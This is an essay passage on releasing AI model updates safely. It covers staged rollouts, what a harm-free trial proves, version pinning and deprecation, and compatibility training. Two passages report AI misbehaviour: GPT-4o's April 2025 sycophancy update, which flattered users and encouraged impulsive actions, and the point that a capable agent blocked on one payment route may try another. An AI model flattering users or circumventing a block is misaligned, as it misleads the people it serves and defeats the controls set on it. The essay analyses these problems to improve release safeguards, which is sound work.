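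5. Otherwise the share of users rises to 5%, 20%, 50% and finally 100%. In Uber's example, each stage lasts a day.

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide to the same practice, explains why the control group is necessary. Comparing a service before and after an update is unreliable because people use it differently on weekends and many other things change over time. In the guide's example, a new version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the failure rate for the whole service is 1%, which might be mistaken for normal variation. The problem is obvious when engineers look at the two groups separately.

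Staged rollouts work well for faults like this. The navigation company Waze estimates that they can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, according to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*.

### An improvement doesn't set off the alarm

Zhao and colleagues designed their rollouts to check whether an update makes anything worse. The bookkeeper's new assistant doesn't crash, and it finishes more of the tasks it starts, so the usual measures would show no problem as the rollout grew from 1% to 5% to 100% of users.

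The provider could catch the change by counting completed payments. In the opening example, the old assistant completes about 3 of every 1,000 payments it attempts and the new one about 540. A control group would reveal that difference within hours, possibly before any forged invoice arrived. But somebody would have to decide in advance to count completed payments and to treat a sudden rise as a reason to pause the rollout.

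Google advises engineers to choose perhaps a dozen metrics at most, because each one needs a sensible threshold and staff learn to ignore a system that raises false alarms. An agent can do far more than a dozen things, so it seems best to track the actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

Google also describes *traffic teeing*, in which the provider sends copies of real requests to the new version and discards its responses. A provider could use this to see what the new assistant tries to do with the bookkeeper's actual instruction before it can do any damage. Teeing is harder with agents than with web pages because an agent's second step depends on what happened after the first, so the provider would need a copy of the payment page, as with a regression test.

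### Who goes first

Of the groups that might get an update early, only a random sample shows how unprepared users fare, and only if the provider gives them no special preparation. Even a random sample can mislead if it is drawn from too narrow a population. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a company that tests a feature in a couple of cities and then releases it in all of them.

Volunteers who sign up for an early version look for problems and describe the ones they find. But they know the version is new, so their expectations are less likely to be out of date.

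Employees know even more, and may not be using quite the same product. In March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that it would clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. A bug made it keep clearing the reasoning at every turn, which made the agent forgetful. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the bug got past code reviews, automated tests and staff use. Two unrelated experiments had made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version. Users complained about this lost capability, but they could have taken longer to notice an added one.

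Some companies also choose their first users to keep a model away from people who might misuse it. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start, so it gave the model to selected partners under terms that limited its use to cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners, along with more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software.

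That is a sensible use of a restricted release, but it addresses nearly the opposite of the bookkeeper's problem. The danger it addresses comes from people who know exactly what the model can do. The partners also knew, because Anthropic had told them and they had signed up for it. A year of trouble-free use by security teams would therefore be little evidence of what happens when a small firm with old permissions gets the same model.

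Anthropic's precautions for internal use are more relevant. For the first time, the company spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behavior before widespread internal use, in case the model damaged internal systems. Staff got access on February 24. The system card still describes a few problematic actions by early versions, as well as problems in the company's safety processes that Anthropic found only after internal use had begun.

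Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that Anthropic considered it similar in capability to Mythos Preview, and that the US government ordered restrictions within days. By September, Fable 5.1 was generally available, while Mythos 5.1 was still limited to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The months of restricted access gave Anthropic time to build safeguards against misuse, but did not test how ordinary customers would cope with the new capabilities.

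### What silence proves

Suppose a provider does everything right, gives an update to 10,000 random users, and hears of no harm. If each user independently has a probability p of being harmed, the probability that none of n users is harmed is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an update harms each user independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no cases among n users is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If a staged rollout to 10,000 users finds no cases, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is therefore about 3 in 10,000. If the provider then releases the update to 10 million people, the result is still compatible with about 3,000 cases.

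Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for harm, how many patients it included and for how long. The answers can change the bound a great deal:

| What the provider knows about its 10,000 early users | Harm still possible among 10 million users |
|---|---|
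| They resemble everyone else, and every case would reach the provider | 3,000 cases |
| They resemble everyone else, but only one case in ten would reach the provider | 30,000 cases |
| Only users with an old payment permission are at risk: 1% of all users, but 0.1% of the early group | 26,000 cases |
| The trial lasted one day, and the risk is the same every day | About 1 million cases in a year |

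These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero in every row. In the third row, the early group includes only ten people who could have been harmed, so the absence of accidents among them is weak evidence of safety. The last row assumes that a daily risk of 3 in 10,000 continues for 365 days, which would affect about 10% of users.

Harm from outdated expectations fits the lower rows better than the first. This harm depends on old permissions, instructions and checking habits. New customers don't have these, and enthusiasts may already have reviewed theirs. The harm can also take months to appear, and the people involved may not report it, as with the salary files that Copilot can expose.

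A Windows 10 update caused a rare harm of this kind in October 2018. It included a new step to remove empty duplicate folders, which users had complained about. But some people had moved their Documents folder to another drive and left files in the old one, and the update deleted those files. Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018) puts reports of data loss at one in 10,000 installations. At that rate, a trial on 10,000 computers has a 37% chance of finding no cases.

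The staged rollout limited the damage. Microsoft had offered the update only to people who went looking for it, and paused it after two days. It had planned to start automatic delivery on October 9, according to TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft pulls Windows 10 October 2018 Update*. Volunteer testers had reported lost files as much as three months earlier, but Microsoft missed their reports among the other feedback. It later let testers mark how severe a problem was, so that a few serious reports would stand out.

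### When confusion looks like success

Companies often judge an early version by how much people use it. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on Microsoft's msn.com that shows the risk of this. For some visitors, Microsoft replaced a button that opened Outlook.com with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the button next to it rose by 27%.

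The increase looked like a great result, but it shrank rapidly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues believe that people kept clicking because they expected the button to do what it used to do, and then tried the one next to it to see whether that was broken too. The extra clicks therefore probably didn't show enthusiasm for the change. Microsoft stopped the experiment early to avoid annoying people further.

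A longer trial would help, because confusion about a button wears off, but it could also introduce a different error. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) points out that clicks per active user can rise in a test while total use falls, because the average excludes people who have left.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made a larger mistake of this kind with ChatGPT. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update changed the model's behavior rather than adding a capability, but it could still make users' expectations outdated. Someone who had counted on ChatGPT to find the weak points in a plan might now get only praise.

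OpenAI published two accounts of its GPT‑4o update. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the review in detail. The *offline tests*, which run a model on prepared questions before release, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in *A/B tests* seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

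Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder, summarizing a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's behavior found it too sycophantic, and that managers approved it because users of that version came back more often. In both accounts, people who talked to the model noticed something that the numbers did not show.

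The A/B test was also a poor check on this update. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the same kind of rating to help judge the result. If people tend to reward agreement, both the training and the test will favor a model that agrees too much.

An agent with a new ability could pass such a test just as easily. On Wednesday afternoon, the bookkeeper might well give the assistant a thumbs-up for processing the invoices so quickly. The rating would change only after someone noticed the forged invoice, and by then the update might have reached every customer.

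OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase before some launches for users who want to give feedback, which should bring in more careful observations, though from volunteers. Its promise to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations, matters more for users whose expectations are out of date. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

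### What a rollback can't undo

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI knew that the update had gone wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. That is fairly quick for a service with 500 million weekly users, but the new version had been live for everyone since Friday.

A rollback restores the old model but doesn't undo the harm the new one has already done. It can't take back advice that somebody has followed or recover money that an agent has sent to a forger. Google's calculation for early releases has the same gap, since it counts failed requests and explicitly excludes incidents such as data leaks. Early users would otherwise bear the full harm of any problem the rollout uncovers, so the provider needs to limit an agent's irreversible actions during the early stages, for example by capping payments or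 delaying them for a day.

Withdrawing a version can also upset people who depend on it, as happened when OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025 and then brought it back.

### Two versions under one name

A drawback of gradual release is that, for days or weeks, people who think they are using the same product are using different versions. If the bookkeeper asks whether the assistant ever pays anything, a colleague whose account hasn't received the update can truthfully answer no. Advice on a forum goes out of date for some readers before others. Users can't easily check which version they have.

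Changes that reach users unevenly also make problems harder to diagnose. Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026 affected different groups of users on different schedules. Their combined effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline, and at first the company struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

A staged rollout can confuse users because accounts receive the update at different times, but releasing to everybody at once would usually be worse. Everyone's expectations would go out of date on the same day, and every customer would be equally unprepared for the first forged invoice. The provider can reduce the confusion by showing in the product which version an account has and when it received it.

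The provider could also move a whole firm to the new version together, so that the advice colleagues give each other about the assistant stays accurate. This would also make the comparison between versions cleaner. If two colleagues share an inbox and only one has the new assistant, it may pay bills that the other's assistant would have listed, which distorts the results for both groups. However, moving whole firms together weakens the statistical evidence. If 10,000 early users work in 100 firms and harm depends on how each firm has set up its permissions, the provider has closer to 100 independent observations than 10,000, and a trial without incidents would still be consistent with harm in about 3% of firms.

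## When does keeping the old behavior available help?

A staged rollout determines who gets an update first, but in the end everyone gets it. A provider can also let customers keep what they had, or leave new abilities off until customers ask for them. A *compatibility mode* is a way to do either once the update exists. Providers have four main options:

- They can let developers pin a snapshot, and keep running that version of the model until they retire it.
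- They can leave the old model on the menu of a chat app for a while, next to the new one.
- They can release a new ability as an *opt-in*, which stays off until a customer turns it on.
- They can train the new model to keep giving the answers that the old one got right.

Pinning the old assistant would have protected the bookkeeper for a time, because that version could almost never complete a payment. Training the new assistant to preserve the old one's right answers would not have protected the bookkeeper.

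### Old interfaces are cheap, old models are not

The payments company Stripe has shown how easily ordinary software can preserve old behavior. Stripe names its API versions by date. An account locks to the current version when it makes its first request, according to *Why Doesn't Stripe Automatically Upgrade API Versions?*, a post by one of the company's engineers. When Stripe renamed a field from `name` to `account_holder_name`, programs on older versions could keep using `name`.

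Stripe does this without running old copies of its software. *How should Stripe deprecate APIs?*, an account of the company's strategy from around 2016, describes a single up-to-date implementation with a translation layer on top. A talk summarized by InfoQ explains how the layer handles a request:

1. An adapter rewrites the old request so that it looks like a modern one.
2. The current software processes it.
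3. The adapter converts the answer back to the old format.

Most of the changes concern presentation, so the adapters do little. Customers on an old version should also benefit when Stripe fixes a fault in the current software, since that software handles their requests.

An adapter could have solved some of the problems developers have had with language models, such as by changing GPT-4's "Yes" back to the lowercase "yes" that programs expected in 2023. But no adapter can reproduce how the old model would have summarized a contract, because that depends on the old model's weights. A provider that wants to offer the old behavior therefore usually has to keep running the old model on expensive chips.

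A program that stays on an old version of an API can still fail with a new model. Anthropic's API also has dated versions, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that the version of October 21, 2026, removed three settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. Developers can stay on an earlier version, but Claude 4.7 and later models still return an error there if a program changes those settings.

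### How long a pin lasts

Providers promise a minimum period of notice before they retire a model:

| Type of model | Minimum notice |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, publicly released models | 60 days |
| OpenAI, generally available models | 6 months |
| OpenAI, specialized variants and image models | 3 months |
| OpenAI, preview models | Can be as short as 2 weeks |

OpenAI allows itself to give shorter notice before shutting down a model for safety or legal reasons. It may also sell some developers dedicated capacity so they can keep using a model after its shutdown date. In October 2026 it gave three months' notice for its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots, which appear to be generally available models, and did not explain why the notice was shorter. A developer on OpenAI's community forum complained that the required notice was missing.

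A pinned model version usually stays available for a year or two. The GPT-4o snapshot dated August 6, 2024, is due to shut down on January 14, 2027, after about 29 months. The Claude Opus 4.5 snapshot dated November 1, 2025, will last less than 15 months.

After a model's retirement date, requests to it normally fail. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of Make, an automation service, that any workflow using two retiring Claude models would stop working, and told them to choose a replacement. Microsoft's Azure cloud service instead planned to start upgrading standard deployments of GPT-4o automatically on March 9, 2026, three weeks before the model's retirement, according to *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a third-party monitoring page. Like Google's redirect from Gemini 3.7 Flash, an automatic upgrade gives no error message to customers who missed the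 announcement.

The change can also be large. Anthropic recommends that users of Opus 4.5 move to Opus 5.5, which means skipping Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5. While a developer stays on the pinned model, expectation drift nearly stops because the model does not change. When they move, they get the changes from five releases at once, and some of their old permissions and workarounds may not suit any of those releases.

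Developers can avoid the worst of this by testing each new release while the pinned one stays in production. OpenAI advises them to run representative requests through both models before switching. But people tend to leave a working version alone. The Stripe engineer observes that most customers don't hurry to upgrade, and some never do. Stripe is able to keep old versions running for them, but AI companies mostly don't keep old models available indefinitely.

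### The GPT-5 launch

OpenAI gave ChatGPT users no transition period when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. It removed eight older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for most users. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, quotes release notes saying that existing conversations would open in the closest GPT-5 equivalent. Developers could still use the old models through the API.

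The complaints began almost immediately. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes people whose work routines had broken and others who felt they had lost a companion. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By August 12 it was available to all paying users. Altman also admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on for work "was a mistake."

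This is good evidence that forced migration causes problems for users, although nobody seems to have measured how large they are. The complaints came mostly from social media, where the unhappiest users are the loudest, and they were about lost capabilities and changes of style. Willison quotes a user who wrote that creative collaboration and emotional nuance felt different enough in GPT-5 to interfere with their work. Neither Willison nor Platformer reports a complaint that GPT-5 could do something new and unwanted. We would expect no such complaints if people are slow to notice added capabilities.

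GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for another six months. Altman had promised plenty of notice before any later removal, but OpenAI announced the retirement on January 29, 2026, and removed the model on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work, and that their feedback had shaped the personality and customization options of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It added that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

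That figure makes the transition look more complete than it probably was. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying customers, so the share among people who could choose it must have been higher. Fortune (2026) estimated that 0.1% could mean about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The number may well be larger, since ChatGPT already had 700 million weekly users when GPT-5 launched.

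How long people could keep GPT-4o also depended on how they accessed it. OpenAI said business customers could use it in their custom assistants until April 3. VentureBeat reported that the API's chat version was due to end on February 16. Developers who had pinned a dated snapshot have until January 2027. App users, whose use was the most personal, had no way to pin it.

### Training a new model to keep old answers

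If a provider can't keep the old model, it can try to make the new one resemble it where that matters. Bansal and colleagues, who introduced the compatibility score, also proposed a way to raise it. Training normally reduces a *loss*, L, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the right answers. Bansal and colleagues added a second term:

L_c = L + λ·D

For each training example, D equals L if the old model got that example right, and 0 if it didn't. The developer chooses λ, the weight on the new term. With λ = 2, a mistake counts three times as much on an example the old model got right as on one it got wrong.

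In tests, developers could at first make an update more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but further gains in compatibility reduced accuracy much more. Training the new model to imitate the old one's predictions worked less well, partly because the new model was then learning from a less accurate one.

Later researchers count *negative flips*, cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), a study done at Apple, measured them as a share of all test cases. When Meta's Llama 2 replaced Llama 1 on a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, accuracy rose only from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of the answers went from right to wrong, and about as many went from wrong to right.

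MUSCLE is a method for reducing such flips in a model that a developer has adapted to one task with an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights. The developer first trains an adapter for the new model in the ordinary way, then trains it further. Wherever it predicts the next token correctly, the training pulls it toward the new model's predictions, and wherever it is wrong, toward the old model's. The results varied a lot:

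| Update and test | Accuracy before and after an ordinary update | Negative flips, ordinary update | Negative flips, MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2, continuing a passage | 72.7% → 72.9% | 10.3% | 6.1% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, school math | 30.0% → 48.2% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, continuing a passage | 32.4% → 69.8% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, continuing a passage | 69.8% → 78.0% | 3.1% | 3.3% |

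The method helped most when the old and new models were about equally accurate, and made little difference when the new one was far stronger. These models are small and old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones.

Echterhoff and colleagues also wanted the new model to repeat the old one's mistakes when it would be wrong anyway, because users may have learned to work around those mistakes. This comes closer than the other methods to preserving a limitation, but it applies only when both models fail, so it wouldn't stop the new model from doing something the old one couldn't.

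More recent work shows even more clearly that compatibility training leaves room for new abilities. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, updated image classifiers that had to learn new categories, which tends to crowd the old ones and cause errors. During training, they gave the new categories an artificial advantage so that the model had to learn the old ones more firmly, then removed the advantage. The model also learned from the correct answers of the old classifier and of a new one trained in the ordinary way. On a large set of photographs, negative flips fell from 9.15% to about 6%.

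The total error stayed at about 33%. Since errors on old categories fell, errors on new ones must have risen somewhat. Protecting old answers can therefore slightly weaken a new ability, but the researchers still succeeded in adding the one they wanted. Similarly, *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a way to teach a model to decline unanswerable questions while limiting how many right answers it loses.

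None of this would have helped the bookkeeper, because D in Bansal and colleagues' formula is zero wherever the old system failed, and the old assistant nearly always failed at payments.

A related idea is to send only some requests back to the old model. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* tested this by sending the older version the 10% of requests that looked most likely to go wrong. This repaired some negative flips but also lost some of the new model's correct answers. Only one of the three cases the paper discusses in detail showed a clear net gain, of about three more correct answers on a set of 164 programming problems (1.8 points). The method also requires the provider to keep running the old model. Because it looks for likely mistakes, it would probably miss an unexpected payment that the new assistant carried out correctly.

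### What old versions cost

Running old models takes chips that a provider could use for new ones. Anthropic gives this as its reason for retiring models and acknowledges that retirement hurts users who value a particular version and researchers who need it for comparisons. It has promised to preserve the weights for the long term and hopes to make past models available again someday. When OpenAI brought back its older models in August 2025, it limited GPT-4.5 to its most expensive individual plan because, Altman said, the model "costs a lot of GPUs."

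An old model also keeps its old flaws. By August 2025 OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Fortune reports that GPT-5.2 had additional guardrails to detect possible health concerns and discourage the kind of relationship some users had formed with GPT-4o. Those users wanted the old model partly because they disliked the guardrails. A provider can add filters to an old model, but retraining it would change what people asked the provider to preserve. The provider has to decide whether a known flaw is serious enough to override the users' choice. Platformer's columnist, who discloses that their partner works at Anthropic, argues for at least several months' notice before a model is withdrawn, with an exception for catastrophic risks.

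Keeping an old version available can also delay users in learning what newer models can do. Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users had to pick a model from a confusing menu, and Willison notes that many stayed with GPT-4o and missed a year of advances. They may have understood GPT-4o well, but their beliefs about what AI could do were probably out of date. Anyone who decided in 2024 which tasks and files were safe to give to ChatGPT had little reason to reconsider until GPT-5 arrived.

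This is still better than giving people no choice, provided they use the extra time. A company could let the bookkeeper keep the old assistant for three months and show them each week what the new one would have done with that week's invoices. If the company only postpones the switch, the bookkeeper will start using the new assistant in June instead of March, with the same permission in place and no better idea of what it will do.

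### Freezing the model or limiting the action

Suppose the provider offers the bookkeeper a "classic mode" with the old screen, the old list of invoices and the old tone of voice, but runs it on the new model because it no longer wants to run the old one. Everything the bookkeeper sees is familiar, so they would reasonably conclude that the assistant still can't pay bills. But the new model can pay bills, and the assistant has the same payment permission as before. Classic mode could therefore be more dangerous than an obvious redesign, which might make the bookkeeper wonder what else had changed.

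Ordinary software has a mild form of this problem. According to the Stripe engineer, the company creates a new version only when a change might break an existing program. Adding a function doesn't require a new version, so a customer locked to an old one may still be able to call the new function. Stripe's *Upgrade your integration* now says that the version also affects which functions a customer can use, so staying on an old version may block some additions. The other additions matter mainly when the caller is an agent, as with new functions in a library.

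Stripe's strategy around 2016 included building separate APIs for major new functions. For example, it created one for subscriptions rather than extending the one for charges. If an AI provider did the same, and the customer's permissions named each API separately, approval for the old functions would not cover the new ones.

Pinning the old model itself is safer than offering a classic mode because it also preserves the old model's skill level. But pinning keeps only the model fixed. A pinned agent can still use a tool that has gained a new argument, unless the client asks for approval again. Replacing the software that finds documents for the agent can also change its answers. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures the negative flips caused by replacing only this component.

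Taking away a permission, unlike keeping the old model, gives protection that doesn't end when a model is retired. If the accounting software blocks all payments from the assistant, it doesn't matter whether the model is old or new, or how good it is at filling in forms. But the block won't stop an updated assistant from garbling the list of invoices or flattering the bookkeeper. Keeping the old model is the better remedy for those problems.

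Opt-ins work best when a new ability has a clear boundary. *Version Variants* describes a design for ordinary APIs in which a program gets experimental features only if it names them in every request. AI providers can do the same for a new tool. Anthropic, for instance, has let developers opt in to much longer inputs on some Claude models by including a special header, a line of text sent with each request.

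A model that has simply become better at forms has no such boundary, and the provider can't ship it with that improvement switched off. But the provider can put a switch on the action. The bookkeeper's assistant could fill in the payment form, while the software that sends the money waits until someone has turned payments on. The switch has to be in that software. If it is only a line in the system prompt telling the model not to pay, the model can still make payments, and the protection depends on it following the instruction every time. The switch should also cover every route to a payment, since a capable agent that finds one blocked may try another.

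One weakness of opt-ins is that people rarely revisit them. A bookkeeper who turns payments on in March, after watching the assistant handle a few small regular bills, has also approved whatever a better model can do with payments in September. The provider could switch payments off whenever a new model arrives, so that the bookkeeper has to decide again, but repeated requests risk causing approval fatigue.
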